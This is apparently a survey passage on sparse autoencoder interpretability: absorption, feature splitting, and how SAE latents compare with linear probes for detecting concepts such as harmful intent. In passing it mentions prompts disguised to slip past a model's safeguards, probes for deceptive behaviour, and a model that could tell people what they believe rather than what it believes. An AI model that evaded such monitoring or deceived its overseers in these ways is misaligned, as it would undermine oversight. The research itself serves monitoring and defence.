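A dictionary may lack a suitable latent even when the network represents the concept. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two dictionaries for the small model Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. One was trained on web text and the other on conversations with chatbots. Each has 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens. The test concept was the refusal direction, which is the difference between the mean activation at the end of harmful instructions and the mean activation at the end of harmless ones.

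For each dictionary, the experiment used the latents that differed most between harmful and harmless instructions, and found the weighted sum of their writing directions that was closest to the refusal direction. More than 32 latents from the web-text dictionary were needed to get closer to the refusal direction than a single latent from the conversation dictionary. The web-text latent with the largest difference was often active at the end of the assistant's replies. The latent with the second-largest difference was often active on line breaks, frequently in text about chemistry. Another web-text latent seemed to represent mentions of harm, such as "bomb" and "terrorists".

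The likely reason is that the dictionary has a limited number of latents, and web pages often mention harm but rarely contain harmful instructions. The problem was hard to see from the usual quality measures. On chatbot conversations, the web-text dictionary explained 75% of the variance and the conversation dictionary 81%. The experiment covers one small model and one dictionary per data set, so the gap may be larger or smaller in other models.

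Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one to find out what small dictionaries leave out. If the reconstruction improves, the added latent has new information. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. A GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", but the closest latents in a dictionary of 768 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. On text where the "make sure" latent was active, the smaller dictionary's squared error was 0.59 higher than on other text, while the larger dictionary's was 0.29 higher.

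### Several latents for one concept

A larger dictionary may instead divide the concept among several narrow latents, which researchers call feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that detect a word's first letter and found, in one dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, separate latents for words starting with a capital L and a lowercase l. They count a split whenever adding one more latent to a sparse probe raises its F1 by more than 0.03.

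Chanin and colleagues point out that a split like this need not be a problem, because both latents are easy to identify. But scoring latents one at a time then understates how well the dictionary captures the concept. Suppose harmful intent comes in five equally common kinds, such as fraud and stalking, and each kind has a latent that detects it perfectly. Each latent alone has an AUROC of only 0.6 for harmful intent, while their sum has an AUROC of 1.

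Latents can also combine concepts. Leask and colleagues give the example of three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, such as "blue square". This dictionary is sparser because only one latent has to be active at a time, but it has no latent for "blue".

Leask and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training a second sparse autoencoder on the writing directions of 49,152 GPT-2 latents. It broke the latent for Albert Einstein down into parts with labels such as scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given the labels of a latent's parts, a language model picked the matching latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the writing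 directions, so the breakdown is incomplete.

Leask and colleagues call a set of latents canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no latent breaks down into simpler ones). Their results suggest that no dictionary size achieves this, because small dictionaries miss concepts and large ones contain latents that combine concepts. Uniqueness is also doubtful, because *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that only 30% of one dictionary's features recurred with a different random seed. Leask and colleagues studied only two models and no very large dictionaries. They advise trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

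### Absorption

In feature absorption, a latent seems to represent a general concept but stays inactive on some examples of it, because a more specific latent includes the general concept's direction. Suppose a network adds a direction s to the activation of every word that starts with S, and also adds a direction t for the word "short". Both directions have length one, and they are at right angles. The activation for "short" is then s + t. With one latent along s and one along t, both have to be active to reconstruct it. If the "short" latent instead points along s + t, it can reconstruct the activation alone, and the "starts with S" latent can stay at zero. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second uses one active latent instead of two and lowers an L1 penalty from 2λ to about 1.41λ.

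Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss in such cases and reproduced it in a simulation with four features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the general feature's latent did not fire whenever the specific feature was present.

They found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B. One latent detected words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81, but on "short" it was inactive and a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent's cosine similarity with a linear probe for "starts with S" was only 0.12, about a fifth of the first latent's. But its value on "short" was about five times the first latent's typical value, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Setting the "short" latent to zero weakened the model's preference for the correct first letter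 far more than removing any other latent did. That effect disappeared once they removed the "starts with S" direction from the latent.

Absorption occurred in every dictionary tested, including hundreds from other developers, and was more common in larger and sparser ones. No dictionary's latents matched the linear probe. The measure probably undercounts absorption, because it requires the main latents to be completely inactive and one other latent to have a dominant effect. The version in *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, also detects partial absorption, in which the general latent is still active but more weakly, as *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes it.

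Absorption affects concepts based on meaning as well as unusual ones like first letters. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on a small language model of children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one was active on female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent was inactive on "Lily", which had its own latent. A latent for harmful requests could likewise be inactive on requests about bombs if the dictionary also has a bomb latent, and an analyst who checks only the examples that most strongly activate the harmful-request latent would not notice.

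A lenient standard can hide such gaps. In the first-letter test, *Tree SAE* (2026) counts a latent as representing a letter if its F1 exceeds 0.4. A latent that is active only on words starting with that letter can reach 0.4 while missing three-quarters of them.

### Narrow, mislabelled and spurious matches

A latent can also score well because the test examples are too similar to each other. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64. When they tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent was less active on every translation than on the English phrase, and completely inactive on the French one. It apparently represents an English expression rather than a kind of room. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* reports a related problem. Latents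 that detected answerability (whether a question can be answered) in one domain transferred inconsistently to others.

Kantamneni and colleagues also considered whether the drops occurred because their classifiers relied on irrelevant latents. For three tasks, they had a language model rank the top eight latents by how relevant their labels seemed. Using only the most relevant latent raised AUROC on the changed data by 0.024 for "living room" and 0.052 for another task. They concluded that the third task, identifying politicians among historical figures, needed all eight. The gains were much smaller than the original drops, so the main problem was that even the relevant latents were too narrow.

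A search of the labels can miss a latent that detects the concept well. In a task about Italy, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent with an AUROC of 0.989 whose label, which they judged to be wrong, was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Ranking latents on labeled examples finds this one, but searching the labels for "Italy" doesn't. A search can also miss a latent whose label is correct. The best latent for telling whether a historical figure was male had a label about references to women, because low values on it indicate men.

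Ranking latents by how well they separate examples of a concept from other examples can select one that has nothing to do with the concept. In a task to identify headlines from Barack Obama's presidency, the best latent reached an AUROC of 0.782, although its label describes strings of numbers, often with mathematical notation. The headlines from his presidency presumably differed from the others in some irrelevant property.

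In another case, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that distinguished ChatGPT text from human text with an AUROC of 0.82 but was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. They traced this to how the texts ended. The classifiers used only the last token, and the ChatGPT texts ended in a full stop more often, while the human texts more often ended in a space. An ordinary linear probe trained on the same examples was also most active on punctuation, so the fault lies in the examples and not in the dictionary.

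### Concepts that form curves and surfaces

Some concepts have no single direction for a latent to match. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied concepts that vary continuously, such as age, temperature, years and colour. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for these concepts lie along curves or surfaces, which the paper calls manifolds. Moving an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the model appears to use these shapes.

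Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a dictionary can represent a curve:

- In capture, a small fixed group of latents rebuilds the whole curve, such as two for a circle.
- In shattering, each latent covers a separate stretch, such as one day of the week, and latents for different stretches are rarely active together.
- In dilution, many latents cover overlapping stretches, and no small group is enough.

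They tested five designs on Llama-3.1-8B, including TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, and kept only dictionaries that explained more than 85% of the variance. On average, rebuilding a curve took many more latents than the curve had dimensions, which indicates dilution. When the concept was the year, most dictionaries had some latents that responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that responded to the decade. An analyst looking for a single latent whose value rises steadily from 1900 to 2000 would not find one, although the latents together contain the information.

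Grouping the latents afterwards can partly recover the curve. Latents for neighbouring stretches may point in quite different directions, so comparing their writing directions doesn't work well. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which latents are active together, using a model from physics. With sᵢ = 1 when latent i is active and −1 when it is not, the probability of a pattern is proportional to

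exp(sum of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs + sum of hᵢsᵢ over all latents).

The h terms account for how often each latent is active. A large positive J means that two latents tend to be active together, and a large negative J means that they tend not to be, as with "Monday" and "Tuesday" latents under shattering. Groups of latents with strong links, positive or negative, matched the known curves for temperature and colour. The procedure also found a group that nobody had specified, for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still call it an unreliable workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the links less clear.

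### What newer designs improve

Matryoshka autoencoders are the best-tested attempt to reduce splitting and absorption. Bussmann and colleagues divide a dictionary of 65,536 latents into nested parts, consisting of the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, and so on up to the whole. The loss adds up the squared errors of all the parts:

loss = ‖h − ĥ₂₀₄₈‖² + ‖h − ĥ₆₁₄₄‖² + … + ‖h − ĥ₆₅₅₃₆‖².

If the "short" latent is outside the first 2,048, the smallest part has to rebuild "short" without it, so training favors keeping the "starts with S" latent active. The table shows their results for Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active latents per token.

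| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

With five nested parts, training also took about 50% longer.

Matryoshka also did much better on two benchmark scores that measure how cleanly latents separate concepts. But Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that both scores can fall as an autoencoder trains, and advises against using them. Chanin did not audit the absorption measure. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial activations with known features, provides better support for the design. Matryoshka's latents matched the true features best of the five designs tested, although its reconstruction was poor.

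The improvement has limits. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs on their detection tasks and found only a slight, statistically insignificant upward trend for newer ones. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, still found absorption in current designs trained on images, including a soft form in which the general latent's value falls as the specific one's rises. Curved concepts also remain a problem, since Matryoshka was one of the designs Bhalla and colleagues tested. A new encoder can't correct wrong labels or unrepresentative examples.

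### What the absence of a latent shows

If neither search finds a good latent for harmful intent, the network may not represent the concept, the dictionary may have missed it, or the dictionary may have spread it over many latents. If a linear probe on the original activations detects the concept in new examples that rule out shortcuts such as punctuation, the activations contain the information, and the dictionary either missed the concept or spread it out. The probe can't show which, because it doesn't use the dictionary.

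A second probe, trained on all the latents at once, can help to tell these apart. The reconstruction ĥ is a weighted sum of the latents plus an offset, so for any direction w,

w·ĥ = (W_decᵀw)·z + w·b_pre.

Therefore, if a linear score on the reconstruction detects the concept, some linear score on the latents does too. If no linear score on the latents can detect the concept, the reconstruction has lost whatever the first probe used.

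| Probe on activations | Probe on all latents | Best single latent | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | The dictionary spread the concept over several latents |
| Succeeds | Fails | Fails | The dictionary missed the concept |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Undecided |

Real results are rarely this clear-cut. A probe on many thousands of latents needs many examples, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers on latents generally did worse than probes on activations. A dictionary can also lose part of a concept and spread out the rest, as may have happened with the web-text dictionary for Qwen. The refusal direction recomputed from its reconstructions was less similar to the original direction than the one recomputed from the conversation dictionary's reconstructions, and the refusal information that survived was spread over many latents.

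The last row of the table is undecided because a linear probe can fail even when the network represents the concept. The concept may be represented at another layer or in a form that no single direction captures. For example, if the days of the week lie evenly around a circle, no linear score can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days, although each day has its own place on the circle. The analyst may also have defined the concept in different terms from those the network uses, as with black and white discs in Othello. A missing latent and a failed probe together are somewhat better evidence of absence than a missing latent alone, but they don't prove it.

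## Detecting a given concept: sparse autoencoders against linear probes

A linear probe trained on labelled activations usually detects a given concept better than a sparse autoencoder's latents do, even when researchers use the same labels to pick the latents. Three studies from early 2025 compared the two methods directly on more than 600 concepts in total, including harmful intent.

### Choosing a latent by its label or with examples

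Wu and colleagues tested methods for detecting 500 concepts in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers of each. A language model wrote 144 training examples per concept, some with the concept and some without. The evaluation included hard negatives. The table shows the average AUROC and what that means for ranking a positive text against a negative one.

| Method | Mean AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order |
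|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 5.8% |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 6.0% |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 8.3% |
| Latent chosen by its written label | 0.695 | 30.5% |
| PCA | 0.652 | 34.8% |

The concepts came from the autoencoders' label lists on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing dictionaries. Every concept therefore had a latent that supposedly represented it, and those latents scored 0.695 on average. The score could be low because the latents are poor detectors or because the labels describe them badly.

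The 0.917 result helps to separate these causes. Wu and colleagues got it by ignoring the written labels and searching the dictionary for the latent that best separated the training examples. This closed 90% of the gap between the label-chosen latents and the difference in means (0.222 of 0.247). Most dictionaries therefore contained a latent that tracked the concept fairly well, but choosing by label didn't find it. Wu and colleagues caution that their results depend on label quality, and they plan to add new tasks as labelling techniques improve.

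This result counts against the wider version of the claim by Naowarat and colleagues, that unsupervised directions remain useless for a given concept even after a search with labels. It supports the narrower version, because the latents became good detectors only after labelled examples were used to select them. Supervision seems to help with steering in the same way. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports much better results from latents selected and labelled with a supervised procedure. But for someone who already has 144 labelled examples, subtracting two averages is faster than searching a dictionary and usually gives a slightly better detector.

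The choice of concepts also favours the autoencoders, because the concepts came from a list of latent labels, and somebody thought a latent represented each one. A concept from a company's safety policy may have no such latent, so 0.917 is probably an optimistic estimate for concepts chosen without looking at a dictionary.

### A test with 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues took their concepts from existing datasets instead. Their 113 yes-or-no tasks include judging whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows from another, whether a tweet expresses happiness and whether an athlete plays basketball. They expected latents to help most when good training data are scarce. A linear probe trained on few or unreliable labels can easily fit accidental patterns in its training set, while a classifier that uses only 16 meaningful latents has fewer ways to do so.

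The main experiments used the activation of the last token at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The baselines were five classifiers: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. The sparse probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the classes. The latents came from dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents.

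With so many dictionaries and settings, some sparse probe is likely to beat the baselines on a given test set by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore designed a comparison that they call the "quiver of arrows". It imitates a practitioner who has several methods and has to choose one before seeing the test data:

1. Train all the baselines and choose the one with the highest AUROC on validation data, which are labelled examples held out from training.
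2. Record the AUROC of that method on the test data.
3. Add the sparse probes to the set of methods and repeat both steps.
4. Subtract the first test score from the second.

Giving a practitioner an extra method to choose from can lower the test score. Suppose the best baseline scores 0.90 on both the validation and the test data, while a sparse probe scores 0.91 on the validation data and 0.88 on the test data. A practitioner who chooses by validation score will pick the sparse probe, and the test score will be 0.02 lower than with the baseline.

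With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the conditions harder in four ways:

- **Scarce data.** They trained on between 2 and 1,024 examples. Adding sparse probes did not improve the average at any size.
- **Imbalanced classes.** They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, again without an average gain.
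- **Wrong labels.** They flipped up to half of the training labels. The validation labels were then wrong too, so they compared one sparse probe directly with logistic regression. The sparse probe won on some datasets but not on average.
- **Changed test data.** On eight tasks they altered the test examples, for instance by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression generally did better, partly because latents such as the one for "living room" didn't respond to the translations.

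In some conditions the procedure picked sparse probes for as many as 40 datasets, so these averages don't result from the latents going unused. With very few training examples, many methods had perfect validation scores, and Kantamneni and colleagues broke these ties in favour of the sparse probes.

Some design choices favour the baselines and others favour the sparse probes. Kantamneni and colleagues chose layer 20 because the baselines did best there, and a concept might have a cleaner latent at another layer. The sparse probes could use only logistic regression, although that was the most successful baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledge that adding several sparse probes to the quiver at once gives more chances to pick one that overfits, but the sparse probes also did worse in a direct comparison without the quiver. On the other hand, the autoencoders and the numbers of latents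 were chosen partly by looking at test scores, which should help the sparse probes a little. A replication on Llama-3.1-8B, with a different type of autoencoder, found a few more tasks on which the latents did well but no significant average advantage. It did not include the changed test data.

### Evidence from the whole prompt

A concept that appears early in a long prompt may be hard to detect at the last token. One simple remedy is to take each latent's highest value across all tokens. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues tried this on a synthetic dataset about biological weapons and reported a slight advantage over probes on activations. They described the work as preliminary.

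For their baseline, Bricken and colleagues also took the maximum of each entry of the activation. This is a poor way to combine activations, because a single entry seldom corresponds to a concept, so its maximum can come from an unrelated token. Kantamneni and colleagues found that it worked badly, and built a stronger baseline that learns which tokens to read. It uses two directions, q and v, and computes

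score = a₁(h₁·v) + a₂(h₂·v) + …,

where hₜ is the activation at token t. The weights aₜ are the softmax of the products hₜ·q, which means that each weight is proportional to e raised to that product and all the weights add up to 1.

Suppose the activations at a prompt's three tokens have dot products of 2, 0 and 0 with q, which gives weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If their dot products with v are 3, −1 and 0, the score is about 2.25. A probe that applied v only to the last token would give 0 and miss the evidence at the first. Researchers call this kind of classifier an attention probe because the weighting resembles the attention step in a transformer.

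Kantamneni and colleagues compared the methods on a random sample of 60 datasets, using 128 latents for each sparse probe. The table shows how often the sparse probes performed better.

| Latents | Baselines | Latents win |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two, by validation score | Last token or attention probe, by validation score | 8.7% |

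In the middle row, the method reads the whole prompt while the baselines read only its end, so we can't tell whether its wins come from the latents or from reading more tokens. More than half of those wins disappeared once the baselines could also read the whole prompt. The percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, so the drop from 19.6% to 8.7% may involve only five datasets. The drop is good evidence that the baseline matters, but it doesn't measure precisely how much.

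Gallifant and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reported a larger advantage for latents on safety-related datasets. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, Gallifant's group pooled all the latents over tokens and converted each to 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. Their neural baseline used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues applied the same threshold to their own pooled latents, performance got worse.

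These findings needn't contradict each other. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out the two studies also differ in their features and classifiers, so pooling alone may not explain the different results. They still regard the attention probes as direct evidence that a weak baseline can make latents look better.

### Personal data in customer messages

One positive result holds up against attention probes. The interpretability company Goodfire worked with Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to an AI agent. Training on customers' real data would have raised privacy problems, so the researchers trained every classifier on synthetic messages and tested it on real ones. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports that classifiers on latents found a larger share of the personal data than classifiers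 on activations did. They also beat the attention probes, for which the team had tried many settings and several designs. Rakuten then deployed the classifier on latents.

Goodfire suggests several reasons why this result differs from earlier ones. The change from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the changes in other studies. The task was to classify individual tokens rather than whole prompts. Many messages were in Japanese, which the underlying model, Llama-3.1-8B, handles less well than English. The dictionary was also fairly small, at eight latents per activation dimension, which may have reduced feature splitting. On synthetic English messages, the latents had no advantage.

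The result is still limited evidence for latents in general, because it covers one task with private data and Goodfire sells interpretability tools. A smaller language model fine-tuned for the task matched the classifier on latents when a prediction had to cover exactly the right tokens, and beat it when covering half was enough. The classifier was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, so its success doesn't show that any single latent represents "address" or "phone number". But the result shows that an autoencoder can be useful for detecting a given concept when the training data differ greatly from the data in use.

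### The harmful-intent study

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a similar kind of generalisation and got the opposite result. They wanted to detect harmful requests, whether or not the model would comply. They reasoned that a linear probe might rely on accidental features of the training prompts, while a probe on a few meaningful latents should track the concept.

The team trained probes on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, using 4,046 prompts. The harmful requests came from one public collection and the harmless ones from another. The team disguised some of the harmful requests to get past the model's safeguards, and changed other prompts so that harmful-looking text had an innocent purpose. The out-of-distribution test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with kinds of disguises and innocent changes that were not in the training data.

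The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training prompts and on new prompts of the same kind, and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution prompts. The best single latent couldn't fit even the training prompts. About 20 latents were enough to fit them, and probes on that many latents also did almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind. But they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the out-of-distribution prompts, where Smith and colleagues had expected them to do better.

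The original dictionaries were trained on ordinary text, which contains few chatbot conversations. Further training on chat data improved the sparse probes but closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe. Training a dictionary from scratch on chat data worked about as well. Adding the probe's own prompts to the further training made no clear difference, and neither did resetting some latents so that they could learn something new. The rarity of the concepts in the training text is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, although Smith and colleagues warn that their measurements may have been too noisy to reveal small effects.

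Pooling over tokens helped much less here than it had for Bricken and colleagues. Smith and colleagues suggest that this is because the model gathers the relevant information at the token that ends the user's message, so a probe at that position can use it without pooling.

The comparison slightly favours the linear probe, because the team had used latents to find formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, and removed these differences before training either kind of probe. Otherwise, the linear probe might have relied on them and generalised worse. The study also covers only one concept in one model, but Smith and colleagues mention that Apollo Research found linear probes better than sparse autoencoders at detecting another concept, deceptive behaviour.

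### Information lost in reconstruction

A commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues argued that the linear probe was bound to outperform a probe on latents. The encoder computes the latents from the activation, so they can't contain any information that the activation lacks, and they usually contain less because the reconstruction is imperfect. The commenter added that each latent is nearly a linear function of the activation, so a probe on latents can learn only some of the functions that a linear probe can.

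A probe on latents can in principle beat a linear probe on activations, even though the latents contain no extra information, because setting negative values to zero can make information easier to use. Suppose one entry of the activation is −2 or 2 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. A linear probe on that entry can't separate the two cases, because 0 lies between −2 and 2. But if one latent is active on positive values and another on negative values, their sum is 2 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, so a linear probe on the latents can separate them.

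To measure how much information the autoencoder loses, Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on its reconstructions and compared them with the probe trained on the original activations. The table shows the drop in AUROC.

| Dictionary | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Out-of-distribution prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

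On prompts like those in training, the loss is negligible. Out of distribution, the AUROC drops by 0.048, from about 0.999 to 0.951, so the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rises from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20. These probes could use the whole reconstruction, so the drop does not come from limiting them to a few latents. Training on reconstructions may also produce a probe with a different direction that happens to generalise worse, so the drop may not be due entirely to lost information.

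A natural remedy is to train the autoencoder to preserve the information that linear readouts use. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tried this on Pythia-160M, a small language model, and compared the result with an ordinary autoencoder on 113 labelled tasks. Probes limited to one, two or five latents did no better with the new autoencoder. Probes on the full reconstructions performed about the same too, so the training may not have preserved any more of the relevant information. The comparison covers only one pair of autoencoders.

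### Concepts spread over many latents

A sparse autoencoder may preserve a concept in its reconstruction but need many latents to represent it. Smith and colleagues had assumed that harmful intent was a simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger and violence. If the model doesn't represent it that way, a probe on a few latents could fail even with a perfect dictionary. "Harmful" may also be too vague and depend on the values of whoever labels the prompts, although Smith and colleagues note that it would then be surprising that linear probes generalise so well.

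Results on familiar kinds of data fit this explanation. In the harmful-intent study, five or more latents closed most of the gap that a single latent left. Kantamneni and colleagues varied the number of latents from 1 to 512 and found that AUROC rose with the number of latents on almost every dataset. The rise was gradual on most tasks, as one would expect if many latents each carry a little of the evidence. On a few tasks, AUROC jumped at a particular number, as if one necessary latent had been added to the probe.

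The same thing happens outside language. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) studies a network that processes particle detector signals. A linear probe predicted errors in a particle's estimated direction with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the study's tests for that concept. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), a supervised linear classifier reached an F1 of about 0.998 on a set of photographs, while the best combinations of latents reached 0.897 for a TopK autoencoder and 0.752 for a ReLU one. This gap overstates the difference between activations and latents, because the classifier had more supervision than the combinations of latents and was scored on the examples it was fitted to.

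Spreading is a weaker explanation for why sparse probes generalise badly. With 20 latents, the probes for harmful intent were nearly perfect on new prompts from the training sources, so they had enough latents for that task and had not merely memorised the examples. They must have used patterns that held in those sources but not elsewhere. Smith and colleagues suggest that a dictionary may represent such patterns just as well as the concept itself, in which case selecting latents can pick up either.

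### Dictionaries with the wrong directions

The remaining explanation is that the autoencoder learned poor directions. Researchers can test this with artificial data, where they can make every concept a single direction and so rule out spreading. *SynthSAEBench* does this and still finds a gap. Linear probes averaged an F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, compared with about 0.88 for the best autoencoder. The probes had about 1.6 million labelled activations for training and tuning, far more than anyone is likely to have for harmful intent, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

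Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, investigated which part of the autoencoder was at fault. The dictionary may contain the wrong directions, or the encoder may activate the wrong latents for the right directions. An encoder computes the latents in one quick step that it learned from the training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced it with a slower search, run separately for each activation h, for the values z that minimise

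½‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the columns of W are the dictionary's directions.

The experiment used artificial activations, and the task was to tell whether the first feature had a value above 0.5. The training data left out certain combinations of features, and the out-of-distribution test used those combinations. For example, if the first feature appears only with the second in training, a classifier may learn to detect the second by mistake and then fail when the first appears with the third.

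With the true dictionary, the search gave about 97% accuracy on the new combinations, whether there were 50 features or 10,000. With the autoencoder's dictionary, the search did little better than the autoencoder's own encoder. The learned directions were therefore the main problem in this experiment, and a better encoder could not make up for them.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues then learned a new dictionary by alternating between the search and small corrections to the directions. With up to 500 features, this method beat a linear probe on the new combinations, with an accuracy of 0.92 against the probe's 0.83. With thousands of features, it fell behind the probe. At 5,000 features, its directions had cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones. More training data greatly improved this method on a small problem with 100 features, but the autoencoders still trailed the linear probe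 however much data they had.

The advantage on real activations was tiny. The table shows accuracy on eight text-classification datasets, with classifiers that could use all the latents.

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| Probe on TopK autoencoder latents | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Probe on latents from the slower search | 92.38% | 95.79% |

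In Gemma, the slower search beat the autoencoder on all eight datasets and the linear probe on six. In Pythia, its lead over the linear probe was about as large as the uncertainty in the probe's score. The test and training examples came from the same sources, so these results don't show whether the better dictionary generalises better to new combinations of concepts in real text.

There is also a theoretical reason to think linear probes are not the best possible detectors. Suppose a model can represent a million concepts, with 100 present at a time. Ignoring constant factors, Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that a nonlinear method can recover the concepts from about 920 dimensions, while linear readouts need about 20,000. Many language models have activations with a few thousand dimensions, between the two figures. But the calculation is about recovering every concept, and a linear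 probe may still detect a single concept well. On harmful intent, the linear probe's AUROC of 0.999 leaves almost no room for improvement.

### The exchange between Marks and Nanda

After the harmful-intent study came out, Marks discussed it publicly with Neel Nanda, a co-author of both that study and the one with 113 datasets. Nanda argued that a complete decomposition of activations into clear concepts should have produced better sparse probes. Marks objected that even a perfect decomposition might not. Marks sees sparse probing as a test of whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, so if they don't, the results count against using interpretability for such tasks in general, not against sparse autoencoders in particular.

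Nanda answered that the team had changed its view of autoencoders for several reasons besides this experiment. Other attempts at practical tasks had also failed, known problems such as absorption had accumulated, and most of the successes seemed narrow or contrived. Nanda also defended detecting harmful intent as a fair test on practical grounds. A sparse probe that came close to the linear probe would have been good enough, but a clear gap suggested to Nanda that the autoencoder had failed to find the right concepts.

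Later experiments support Marks's view that a sparse probe's score is weak evidence of a dictionary's quality, because scores differ little between trained and random directions, or between consistent and inconsistent dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which the encoder or decoder kept its random starting values. On probes with five latents, the partly random versions scored only 3–8% lower. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) describes a method that learns more similar dictionaries from different random seeds, which is an improvement if the aim is to find a network's real concepts. However, the method only about matched the best autoencoders on the 113 tasks.

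The objection doesn't apply to the probes that Smith and colleagues trained on full reconstructions, because those weren't restricted to a few latents. Their drop of 0.048 suggests that the decomposition left out something that mattered for this concept. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also show, using artificial data, that a perfect dictionary can generalise much better than a linear probe, at least when the label depends on a single feature. Marks's doubt remains reasonable for a concept that combines many features, as harmful intent may.

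Marks thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents, for example by excluding those that seem irrelevant. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar on three tasks by having a language model rank the latents' labels, with small gains. Marks expects interpretability to be most useful where labelled examples can't isolate the concept. For example, a model that gives the answer it believes and one that gives the answer it thinks people believe may behave identically on every question people can check. Nobody could then train an ordinary probe to tell them apart. None of the three studies covers this situation, because all of them supply labels for the concept. Another commenter doubted that the problem would arise often if researchers put as much effort into collecting suitable examples as into interpretability.

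## Steering and editing a given concept

In AxBench, Wu and colleagues used the same 500 concepts to test steering and detection. The linear probe, one of the best detectors, was among the worst methods for getting a model to write about the concept. Autoencoder latents also steered badly. Later studies got much better results from latents by choosing them in other ways, some of which need a lot of labelled data.

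### How a latent steers and how a judge scores the result

To steer with a latent, Wu and colleagues add a multiple of its writing direction w to the activation h at every token. The multiple, or dose, is a steering factor times the highest value on record for that latent. Jørgensen and Hansen instead hold the latent at a fixed value c. They rebuild the activation with the latent set to c and then add back the original reconstruction error, which works out as

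new h = h + (c − z)w,

where z is the latent's own value at that token. With c = 100, a token on which the latent is 0 gets a dose of 100, and a token on which it is already 30 gets a dose of 70.

A language model then acts as the judge. It gives each response 0, 1 or 2 points for containing the concept (C), for relating to the user's instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

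score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

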